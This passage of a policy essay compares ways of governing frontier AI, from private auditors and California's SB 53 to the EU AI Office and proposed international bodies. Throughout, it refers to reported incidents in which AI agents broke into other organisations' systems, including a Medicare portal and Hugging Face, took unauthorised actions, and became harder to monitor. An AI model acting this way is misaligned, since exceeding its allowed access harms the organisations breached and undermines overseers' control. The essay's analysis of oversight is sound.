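*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that accepted a private body's oversight would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. If a customer used a model to plan a fraud, for example, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. In return, the developer would have to meet a higher standard of care. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants several private bodies so that their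 methods can compete.

California has adopted parts of Ball's proposal. When he published it, he was a fellow at Fathom, which the state senate's analysts list as the source of SB 813. An earlier version of the bill might have protected certified developers from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. Newsom has ordered officials to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors, due to open by December 2027. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law.

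The obvious danger is that overseers will compete to be lenient. Suppose two licensed companies test for cyberattack capabilities, and one fails a model that would have earned its developer billions. The developer can hire the other company next year. Other developers will hear about it, and the stricter company may go bankrupt without anyone offering a bribe. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar temptation to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

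AI evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI gave METR free access to its models for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that METR used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI may have had no wish to influence the findings, and METR would have struggled to investigate without the models. But a poorer investigator that depended on such gifts would worry that critical findings could lose it the next one.

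California's safeguards address the most obvious conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may charge a developer market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and excludes from the audit anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the developer within the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These rules don't stop a developer from giving next year's contract to someone else.

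Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent a race to the bottom by licensing only regulators that achieve the outcomes it sets. Ball would also have government authorise and oversee the private bodies, and says his proposal includes safeguards against such a race. If the government withdrew a lax body's authorisation, every developer that had signed up with that body could presumably lose its legal protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

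How well this works depends on whether the government can tell a lax regulator from a good one. It can do so for self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it has no way to count the biological attacks a regulator prevented. A private regulator with careless tests for weapons risk would look just as successful as one with excellent tests until a disaster exposed it. Hadfield wants competition because, she writes, there is no established science for evaluating AI risks, but that gap also makes the competitors very hard to judge.

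Newsom's panel, whose four members included Hadfield, recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that auditors would no longer have to please the companies they test to win more work. It also wants auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings. Assigning auditors would probably reduce leniency more than any of California's current rules do. But developers could no longer choose their auditors, which would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped for.

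### How a compact would work

States could also pool their power through an interstate compact, in which several legislatures pass the same text. The text binds each state as both a statute and a contract, and usually creates a commission with a member from each state, a shared budget and its own staff. An AI compact could let Illinois use California's investigators, and let New York question an engineer in San Francisco through a California court. It would also weaken a developer's threat to move from one member state to another, although a state that hoped to attract developers would have little reason to join.

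The Constitution bars states from making compacts without the consent of Congress, but the Supreme Court reads this narrowly. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), companies facing tax audits challenged a compact that Congress had never approved. Its commission could audit a company for several states at once, seek court orders for the company's records and recommend uniform tax rules. The Court upheld the compact by 7 to 2, holding that states need consent only if an agreement increases their power at the expense of federal supremacy. The compact gave its members no power they lacked on their own, and each state could reject the commission's rules and leave at any time.

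An AI compact built in the same way could probably begin work without a vote in Congress. Its commission could run joint audits, share incident reports and draft rules for each state to adopt or refuse. A commission that could halt a training run in California over California's objection would be harder to defend in court without that vote, because the member states would have given it some of their sovereign power. Congressional consent would remove that doubt and turn the compact into federal law, but it would normally need the president's signature, which would give the White House a veto over a body meant to be independent of it.

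State legislators already cooperate in looser ways than a compact. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a national task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The task force can encourage states to pass similar laws but has no power over developers. States can also copy each other, as New York did when it rewrote the RAISE Act to more closely match SB 53. That spares developers some conflicting rules, but only a compact would let one state's officials use another's courts.

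### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but it hasn't done so for these AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The Trump administration has been trying other routes. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicted with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil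 liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state statute. He is right that an executive order can't do it alone. But Colorado, facing suits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI, replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

The president can't dismiss a state official, but he can discourage a legislature controlled by his own party from creating the official's job. In Utah, Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent, but a letter from the White House was enough to kill it in the state senate. The letter, sent to the senate's leader in February 2026, said the White House was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Four months later Fiefia unseated a senator with almost 70 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring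 the bill back.

A statute would be much harder to resist. A House draft of June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of what California, New York and Illinois have done. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed making the federal law a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. The full text of her revision isn't public, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

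Industry has a fair complaint about fifty sets of rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, warned at a debate in December that states might define AI products differently and that small firms would bear the heaviest costs. His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The complaint is weaker for frontier AI laws than for AI laws in general, because frontier laws bind only a handful of very rich developers.

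With new Democratic majorities, Congress is unlikely to pass a bill that simply wipes out state laws. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A later majority in Congress could still undo whatever the states build.

### The Medicare case under a state regulator

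California could have compelled OpenAI to explain the Medicare breach, because the company's headquarters and staff are there. SB 53 was in force when the agent got into the portal, but it probably didn't require a report. The law requires reports only of serious events, and its threshold for catastrophic risk is about as high as the one in the Obernolte and Trahan draft. In his September order, Newsom asked for a wider definition that would cover the "recently reported incidents" in which developers lost control of their systems, which suggests that the current one doesn't.

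Under the wider definition, the current 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 26 August, about two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. A 48-hour limit would have moved the deadline to 13 August. The proposed shutdown power wouldn't have helped, since the agent had finished long before anyone noticed it.

Outside auditors would probably not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI itself was unaware of the June breach. The September order calls for officials to study placing auditors inside the laboratories, but the audits would be periodic and could easily have missed one agent among billions of runs. An annual audit of the kind Illinois will require might not have covered the breach until the following year.

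The president couldn't have dismissed the Californian officials handling the case. The governor could have replaced the head of the emergency office, and only Californians could have voted out the attorney general. Australians would have had no say over either, and might not have heard about the report. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. It doesn't provide for telling a foreign government that an agent has been inside its computers, but California could fix that by adding a line to the statute.

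## The case for regulating from the countries where the firms sell

If OpenAI closed its San Francisco offices, Portugal would lose hardly any tax revenue. A Portuguese government could be strict with the company without worrying about its engineers' incomes or votes. The countries where the firms sell also carry much of the risk. If someone used a model to shut down a hospital's computers in Lisbon, Portuguese patients would suffer. They could vote out the ministers who had allowed the model to be sold, which gives those ministers more reason than Californian officials to worry about the hospital.

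A country can require AI developers to hand over records or let outsiders test their models as a condition of selling there. It can apply the same rule to American and Chinese developers, whereas the American and Chinese governments each have little power over the other's firms.

Closing a market also harms the country that closes it. Hospitals, banks and ministries that had built their work around a foreign model would immediately lose it. Even if the country doesn't need the developers' jobs, it needs their products, so its government can't easily threaten to ban them. The threat is also weaker when the market is small. OpenAI would barely notice losing its Portuguese customers but would certainly notice losing the whole European Union, so the EU is the best test of placing the regulator where the firms sell.

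### The Brussels effect

European rules can also change what companies do outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company obeys a European rule so that it can sell in Europe, then finds it cheaper to obey the rule everywhere than to run two versions of its business. People in other countries get the protection without their governments having to negotiate a treaty. Bradford argues that this depends on five conditions:

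- The market must be large enough that companies won't abandon it. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them fairly well off.
- The regulator must have the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules must be stricter than those of other large markets, because a company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere.
- The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away. Investors can take their money out of Germany, but a company can't take its German customers with it.
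- The company must find it impractical or expensive to behave one way in Europe and another way elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act easily meets the first and fourth conditions. Its rules for frontier models are stricter than anything in US federal law. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the EU's AI Office, which enforces those rules. Whether it meets the fifth is disputed, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides.

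Christoph (2026) argues that AI developers can separate their European business from the rest more easily than companies could under the EU's data protection law. That law made companies rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and they had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessment. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would be expensive.

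They may both be right, but about different rules. If a European rule led a developer to remove dangerous knowledge of viruses during training, users in Brazil would be safer too. If the developer instead complied by adding a filter to the finished model, it could switch the filter off outside Europe. A confidential report to Brussels would help Brazilians only if someone in Brussels acted on it. A developer can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

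Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst whose critique Schwab and colleagues also discuss, doubts that Europe can repeat its earlier success. He thinks rules of this kind worked abroad when few politicians paid attention to them. Frontier AI gets a lot of attention, and the US government treats control over American developers as a strategic matter.

### Who works at the AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* notes that the Office is part of the Commission's department for communications networks and technology, not a separate agency. One of the Office's six units, the AI safety unit (A3), oversees the most capable models.

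Reports of its size vary, but unit A3, which is only part of the Office, probably had 36 to 38 people when enforcement began. The Croatian news site tportal, relaying a Politico report, puts the staff of A3, which had already been at work for two years, at 37. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) also describes an existing unit. AP wrote in July 2026 that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people", but these were probably A3's existing staff rather than new recruits. Politis reports that the Commission has separately advertised 40 contract posts in two of the Office's units.

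Unit A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, filled in. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but no experience in AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the unit's work on AI safety, came from Google in Zurich. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has already left.

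The unit needs people like Möller and Schellaert because few others know how to test a frontier model. Developers pay them far more than the Commission does. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy group, told Politico that the Commission would have to offer competitive salaries and secure contracts to attract them. Temporary contracts also add to the risk of capture, although nobody has shown that this has affected a case.

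The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They can help judge whether a developer's tests are any good, but they don't replace full-time investigators.

### Its powers since 2 August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce that risk, test for misuse, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

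The Office can first demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. If what it receives isn't good enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and the developer must provide access. According to AP, the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

Under Article 93, the Office can require further safeguards if it has serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk. It can also make the developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

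The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to provide information or access, or for ignoring an order.

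On paper, a unit of fewer than 40 people in Brussels has more power to examine an American model than any AI body in Washington. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, amendments that took effect on 27 July also made the Office solely responsible for supervising systems that a developer builds on its own model. OpenAI therefore can't choose a lenient EU country to supervise a product like ChatGPT under the Act.

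### What the Office has done so far

The Office has used only the first of these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

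In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed over the summer that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

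Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

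On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not announced any model evaluation, any order to add safeguards or withdraw a product, or any fine under these rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests of models that aren't yet on sale.

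Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

The Office also depends on developers' own judgments about safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that they made these decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that outsiders could compare them across companies. Hungary has suggested putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, but American laboratories could refuse to let them in.

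### How independent is it?

The AI Office is fairly independent of the developers. The EU budget pays for it, and no developer can cut that funding or dismiss the Office's head. But the Office has very little independence from the Commission, which can reassign the Office's managers or move its staff to other work without changing the Act.

No national government can order the Commission to drop a case, because the EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from governments. This gives the Office some protection that an ordinary ministry doesn't have. But commissioners normally decide important matters together, and they have concerns other than AI safety.

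Trade policy can interfere with enforcement. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could worsen relations with Washington. In September 2025, the Commission held back a fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports at the time. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, but nothing in the AI Office's structure would prevent a trade official from interrupting an AI case in the same way.

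Industrial ambition could make the Office more lenient or harsher. The European Commission lists "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" among the Office's units, so the Office promotes the AI industry as well as restraining it. The Commission might go easy on every developer because it wants European companies to adopt AI quickly. Or it might be hard on American developers and gentler with Mistral, the French company it would like to see compete with them. A serious case against Mistral would be a good test of the Office's independence, but the Commission hasn't announced one.

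The EU's July amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their own authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that fears about competitiveness had also slowed the Act. The amendments left the duties for frontier models in force, which suggests that the Commission hasn't abandoned those duties to please developers.

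Critics also say the Office is too slow and too small. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times found that shortages of staff and money had hampered it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shortly before the new powers took effect, a group representing small technology companies complained that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission had also missed earlier deadlines, publishing the code of practice in July 2025, more than two months late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

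Virkkunen replies that the EU has enough tools and that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. She points to the panel of 60 experts and to the guidance the Office gives companies on evaluating their models. Delescluse said at a London event in early 2026 that his unit was already talking to most of the leading developers and could move to formal requests, corrective measures and fines if necessary.

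Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and a fine based on a badly prepared case might be overturned in court. The complaint about staff is harder to answer. Unit A3 has to follow several frontier developers, each with far more engineers than the unit has officials. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories noted that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, which would take more people as well as more legal pressure.

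### What smaller markets have built

Few other market countries have anything like the AI Office. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for rules on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen cover at least three of these subjects. Eleven cover all four, but only five have more than one provision on each.

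Most of these countries have assigned AI regulation to existing bodies. About four in five of the bodies surveyed had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and their powers usually cover the companies that use a model. A banking supervisor can make a bank explain why its chatbot gave customers false information about loans, but it may have no right to question the developer that trained the underlying model. Prohibitions in the sample target what people do with AI almost four times as often as what a system can do, so the authorities usually can't act until someone has misused a system.

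Some countries are trying to reach developers directly. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the survey. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

Testing institutes can be useful even if they can't punish anyone. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Other governments can learn from those results without repeating the tests. But the institute depends on developers' cooperation, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in Washington.

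Leicht thinks governments without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI and stop trying to constrain the companies that build it. He is probably right about a country the size of New Zealand, which can decide whether its hospitals may use a model but has little chance of changing how an American company trains one. The EU has a much larger market and legal powers that it has barely used, so it's too early to reach the same conclusion there.

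### The Medicare case under a market-country regulator

If Australia had had a regulator with the AI Office's powers when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, the regulator could have demanded the agent's logs and fined OpenAI for withholding them. EU rules require developers to report incidents at once, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A similar Australian rule that clearly covered internal agents could have prevented most of OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling the government.

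A regulator in Canberra probably wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because it would still have had nobody inside the company watching the agent.

Australian ministers would have controlled the regulator's budget and perhaps whether its head kept the job. The White House could not have dismissed anyone, although it could have put pressure on the ministers. Australians would at least have had a vote on the government responsible for the regulator, which they would not have had if the regulator were American or Californian.

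That advantage does not extend beyond the regulator's own jurisdiction. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where incidents had affected the EU, and an Australian regulator would have put Australia first. If the agent had entered a health portal in Fiji instead, the Fijian government could have threatened to close its market to OpenAI, but losing that market would hardly have affected the company.

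## The case for a body run by several countries

Fiji would have more leverage over OpenAI if it shared a regulator with Germany, Canada and thirty other countries. If a developer's AI agent broke into a Fijian health portal, the developer could lose access to all those markets at once. The regulator would also have obligations to Fijians, because Fiji would be one of its members.

Supporters of a joint regulator usually begin by arguing that because AI affects people everywhere, it would be unfair for any single government to control how the world oversees it. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Hall, a computer scientist in Southampton, both sat on the UN advisory body that first made this case in 2023.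 They write that most countries can't regulate frontier AI on their own, and that many will import rules they had no voice in making. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gives a more practical reason. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need countries to cooperate.

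The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best example of what supporters of a multinational body fear. It led the European AI Forum to demand an immediate summit on European "AI sovereignty" in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), although the forum wanted Europe to build its own models rather than share control with other countries. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Foreign governments whose hospitals and ministries used the models had no formal part in those talks.

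A joint body should also be harder to capture. A president who wants a national agency to drop a case may be able to fire its head, but couldn't fire someone appointed by thirty governments. A developer that wanted a softer rule would have to persuade ministers from many countries, most of which have no frontier laboratory to lose. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adds that a permanent staff independent of the member governments seems to make an international organisation more credible and effective.

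This protection is weaker if one member matters much more than the others. The United States was the largest funder of the World Health Organization until it decided in January 2025 to leave, and the organisation then cut its planned budget by about a fifth. An AI agency that relied on American money could face the same threat the first time it criticised an American developer. Developers can also approach many governments at once. Chesterman and Hall complain that Sam Altman talked casually about joining the G7 leaders at their summit in Évian, where companies had entered "rooms once reserved for states".

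### A single agency

Chesterman and Hall want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would keep a shared evidence base on AI's risks, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and help governments train their own regulators. Governments could also use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, but it would not license every model.

They propose that a coalition of willing states could start the agency with scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies", without waiting for a universal treaty. Their list of likely founders includes Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. They write that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but that neither should be able to delay the start.

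The newspaper article doesn't propose a seat, a source of funding or a voting rule. That is forgivable in a short piece, but these choices would decide how independent the agency was. Companies' place in the founding coalition needs particular care, because a developer that helped pay for the agency could threaten to withdraw its money.

The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would also have almost no authority of its own, even though they write that industry's voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority". If OpenAI refused to share an incident report, the agency would have to ask a member government to demand it. The agency would mainly benefit countries such as Kenya, which could use its tests and training without building an institute the size of Britain's.

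OpenAI's leaders have proposed a much stronger body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could inspect AI systems and restrict their deployment. The UN Foundation's newsletter, Regroup Playbook, objects that the IAEA tracks scarce physical materials, while anyone who gets hold of an AI model can copy it.

### A standards board

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, thinks there is currently little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes an international standards body that could exist within months. He bases it on three older organisations, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.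 All three assess whether governments regulate companies properly, and do not inspect the companies themselves.

The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, and no parliament had to ratify a treaty. It examines each country's laws and regulators and puts countries that do badly on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Members must require extra checks on transactions with blacklisted countries. Many banks stop doing business in those countries because a bank that handles a risky customer badly can face billions of dollars in fines and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards.

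Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating those standards, recommends the same model in Fortune (2026). She concedes that the model is far from perfect but says it changed behaviour on a large scale because the coalition was wide enough to make evasion costly.

Trager's AI board would begin in the same way, with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. Its members would agree on standards and write them into their own laws. The standards could forbid deploying models that pose serious biological risks, or require developers to accept outside evaluation. They could also allow AI systems to build their own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop them. Trager wants the board to update its rules quickly after an incident, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

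The board could check much of this from a distance. Trager notes that it could learn whether American law requires developers to report incidents by reading the law, without sending inspectors to California. But a country may not enforce its laws. To see what developers do, he proposes collecting data from the companies that supply their computing power and making agreements under which leading developers share information directly. Developers could presumably refuse to sign those agreements.

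The FATF's record with medium-sized countries supports Trager. It put Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa on its grey list in the early 2020s, and all three tightened their rules and came off it. The United States is a harder case. In 2016 the FATF found that American law let people hide who owned a company, but it didn't grey-list the country. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury stopped applying it to American companies. The FATF's members would have known that grey-listing the country that issues the dollar would hurt every bank in the system.

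The aviation model is attractive for a different reason, which is that countries agreed on technical standards while still disagreeing about competition. When more than 50 countries met in Chicago in 1944 to negotiate civil aviation rules, the United States wanted open competition and Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and control fares. They never really settled that argument, but they agreed on shared standards for things like weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, and the convention they signed created ICAO to oversee them. Regroup Playbook suggests a similar split for AI, in which a body open to all countries would handle safety standards, and smaller agreements would cover export controls and access to computing power.

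It also recommends separating accident investigations from lawsuits, as aviation does. Pilots and airlines can report a near miss without fear that someone will use the report against them in court, although regulators still punish gross negligence. Similar protection could make AI developers quicker to admit incidents. But aviation investigators can usually examine the wreckage as well, whereas an AI developer may hold the only complete logs, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

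Powerful national regulators do much of the enforcement of aviation standards. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's regulator no longer met ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines couldn't open new American routes until the FAA restored the country's rating in 2023. This gave Mexico a strong reason to comply. An AI board would lack this kind of support if the United States stayed out, and there might be no regulator able to put the same pressure on the United States if it fell short.

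### Certifying countries instead of firms

Trager's board would rest on an idea that he and eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft, had worked out in detail in 2023. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the firms to national regulators. It would work like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators that oversee them.
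2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator, which licenses the firms on its territory.
3. The international organisation audits the country. Its auditors check that the law contains the standards and that the regulator can reliably enforce them.
4. If the country passes, the organisation certifies it.
5. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
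6. To keep its own certificate, a member may have to put these trade bans into its law.

Suppose a developer moved its training to a country whose regulator had a strict statute but only four inspectors, and had never refused a licence. The country would fail the audit. A German hospital could no longer buy the developer's model, and a German carmaker that had built the model into its cars might not be able to sell them in Japan. The host country's government would have to make its regulator stricter or accept an AI industry with few customers abroad.

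Sanctions are usually weak because every country is tempted to keep trading and let the others bear the cost. Under the sixth step, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, when normally they have to act together to enforce them. They also cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties have mostly failed, but that those with a trade component were much more likely to work.

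Certification avoids one of the main objections to an international inspectorate, which is that some governments might join it to steal laboratories' secrets. Trager and colleagues write that countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under certification, American officials would inspect OpenAI and Chinese officials would inspect DeepSeek, and foreign auditors would deal only with those officials. A country without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms, but no country would have to.

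The drawback is that the home country's officials would still do nearly all the important work inside the firm. If they overlooked something, the foreign auditors would probably overlook it too, unless it showed up in the regulator's own records. An auditor could notice that a regulator had never fined anyone, but would find it much harder to tell whether there had been nothing to punish or whether a minister had told the regulator to leave a favoured company alone.

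The United States would probably fail an honest audit against the international standards today, and a law creating a federal regulator might not be enough to change that. If the standards required the heads of each country's regulator to be removable only for cause, Congress probably couldn't comply after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The organisation could then drop the requirement or refuse to certify the country that makes many of the best models. If it refused, its members would have to stop buying those models, which would hurt their own hospitals and banks first.

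Trager's 2026 essay partly answers this problem by looking at what AI developers have to buy. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, Germany makes precision optics, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials that chipmakers need. If these countries refused to export to an uncertified country, they could slow its developers, even those with no foreign customers. But Taiwan depends on American support against China, and the Netherlands and Germany depend on American protection through NATO, so it's hard to imagine any of them cutting off American chipmakers over an AI audit. They could more plausibly cut off a smaller country that offered developers a refuge from regulation.

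The choice of founding document also matters because of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but isn't a member of the UN. A UN agency would probably exclude it. A board founded by a declaration could include it under another name, as the FATF's regional group for Asia and the Pacific does, though China might then refuse to join.

Software is also harder to stop at a border than a car or an aircraft. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would therefore have to evolve. If a developer in an uncertified country released a model's weights openly, people in every certified country could download them within hours.

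### A network of national institutes

The fourth design already exists. Several governments set up AI safety institutes after Britain's first AI summit in 2023, and since 2024 these have worked together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes compare ways of testing models and run some tests jointly. Each stays in its own country, and its government pays for it. The network can't give orders to developers or members.

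A network appeals because its members don't have to agree on much. Bennett School (2026), a Cambridge policy institute, argues that countries can coordinate without a single authority as long as their different rules achieve the same things. One country might license developers and another might make them liable for damage, but both could still test for the same dangers and recognise each other's results. Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly expected several overlapping institutions to emerge, because it thought AI raised too many different problems for one global body.

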